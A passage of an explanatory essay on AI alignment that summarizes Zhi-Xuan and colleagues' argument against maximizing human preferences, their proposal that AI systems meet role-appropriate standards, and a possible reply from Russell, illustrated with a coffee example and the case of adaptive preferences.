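Even if a person's preferences were complete and never changed, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not want a machine to maximize them. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that a ranking leaves out those reasons, so a machine that has only the ranking can't tell how the person would want it extended to something new. People also adapt their preferences to what they can get, as Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have long pointed out. For example, a woman whose family kept her out of school may no longer want to learn to read. Expected utility theory doesn't address this problem because it is about how to pursue preferences, not which ones are worth having.

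Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an AI system should meet standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. It doesn't presume to know what a user wants, and they cite the original assistance-game paper for this point. When the user faces incomparable options, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. It understands the values behind her requests, which can take priority over the requests, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help her hurt them.

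They would keep learned reward functions for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. They also think companies already train assistants to meet a standard, though they call this preference learning. A rater who judges whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful is applying those criteria to the answer rather than reporting what she wants from life.

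This works rather well for Nora's late coffee. A good assistant might mention that the coffee could be keeping her awake and then make it, without having to work out whether drinking it is a mistake. But if she told it that morning to refuse her, it has to decide which instruction expresses her values from only her words and behavior. People's idea of a good assistant also comes from human assistants, none of whom could redesign a city, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to work out what the standard should require.

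Russell uses "preferences" for everything a person cares about, so he could reply that they already include how people want machines to treat them. Much of the disagreement would then be about words, but the case of the woman who never went to school shows that some of it is substantive. Suppose that none of her preferences, including those about what to want, count against her staying illiterate, and that nobody else minds. A machine that realizes human preferences then has no reason to offer her lessons, but a good assistant might still offer them.
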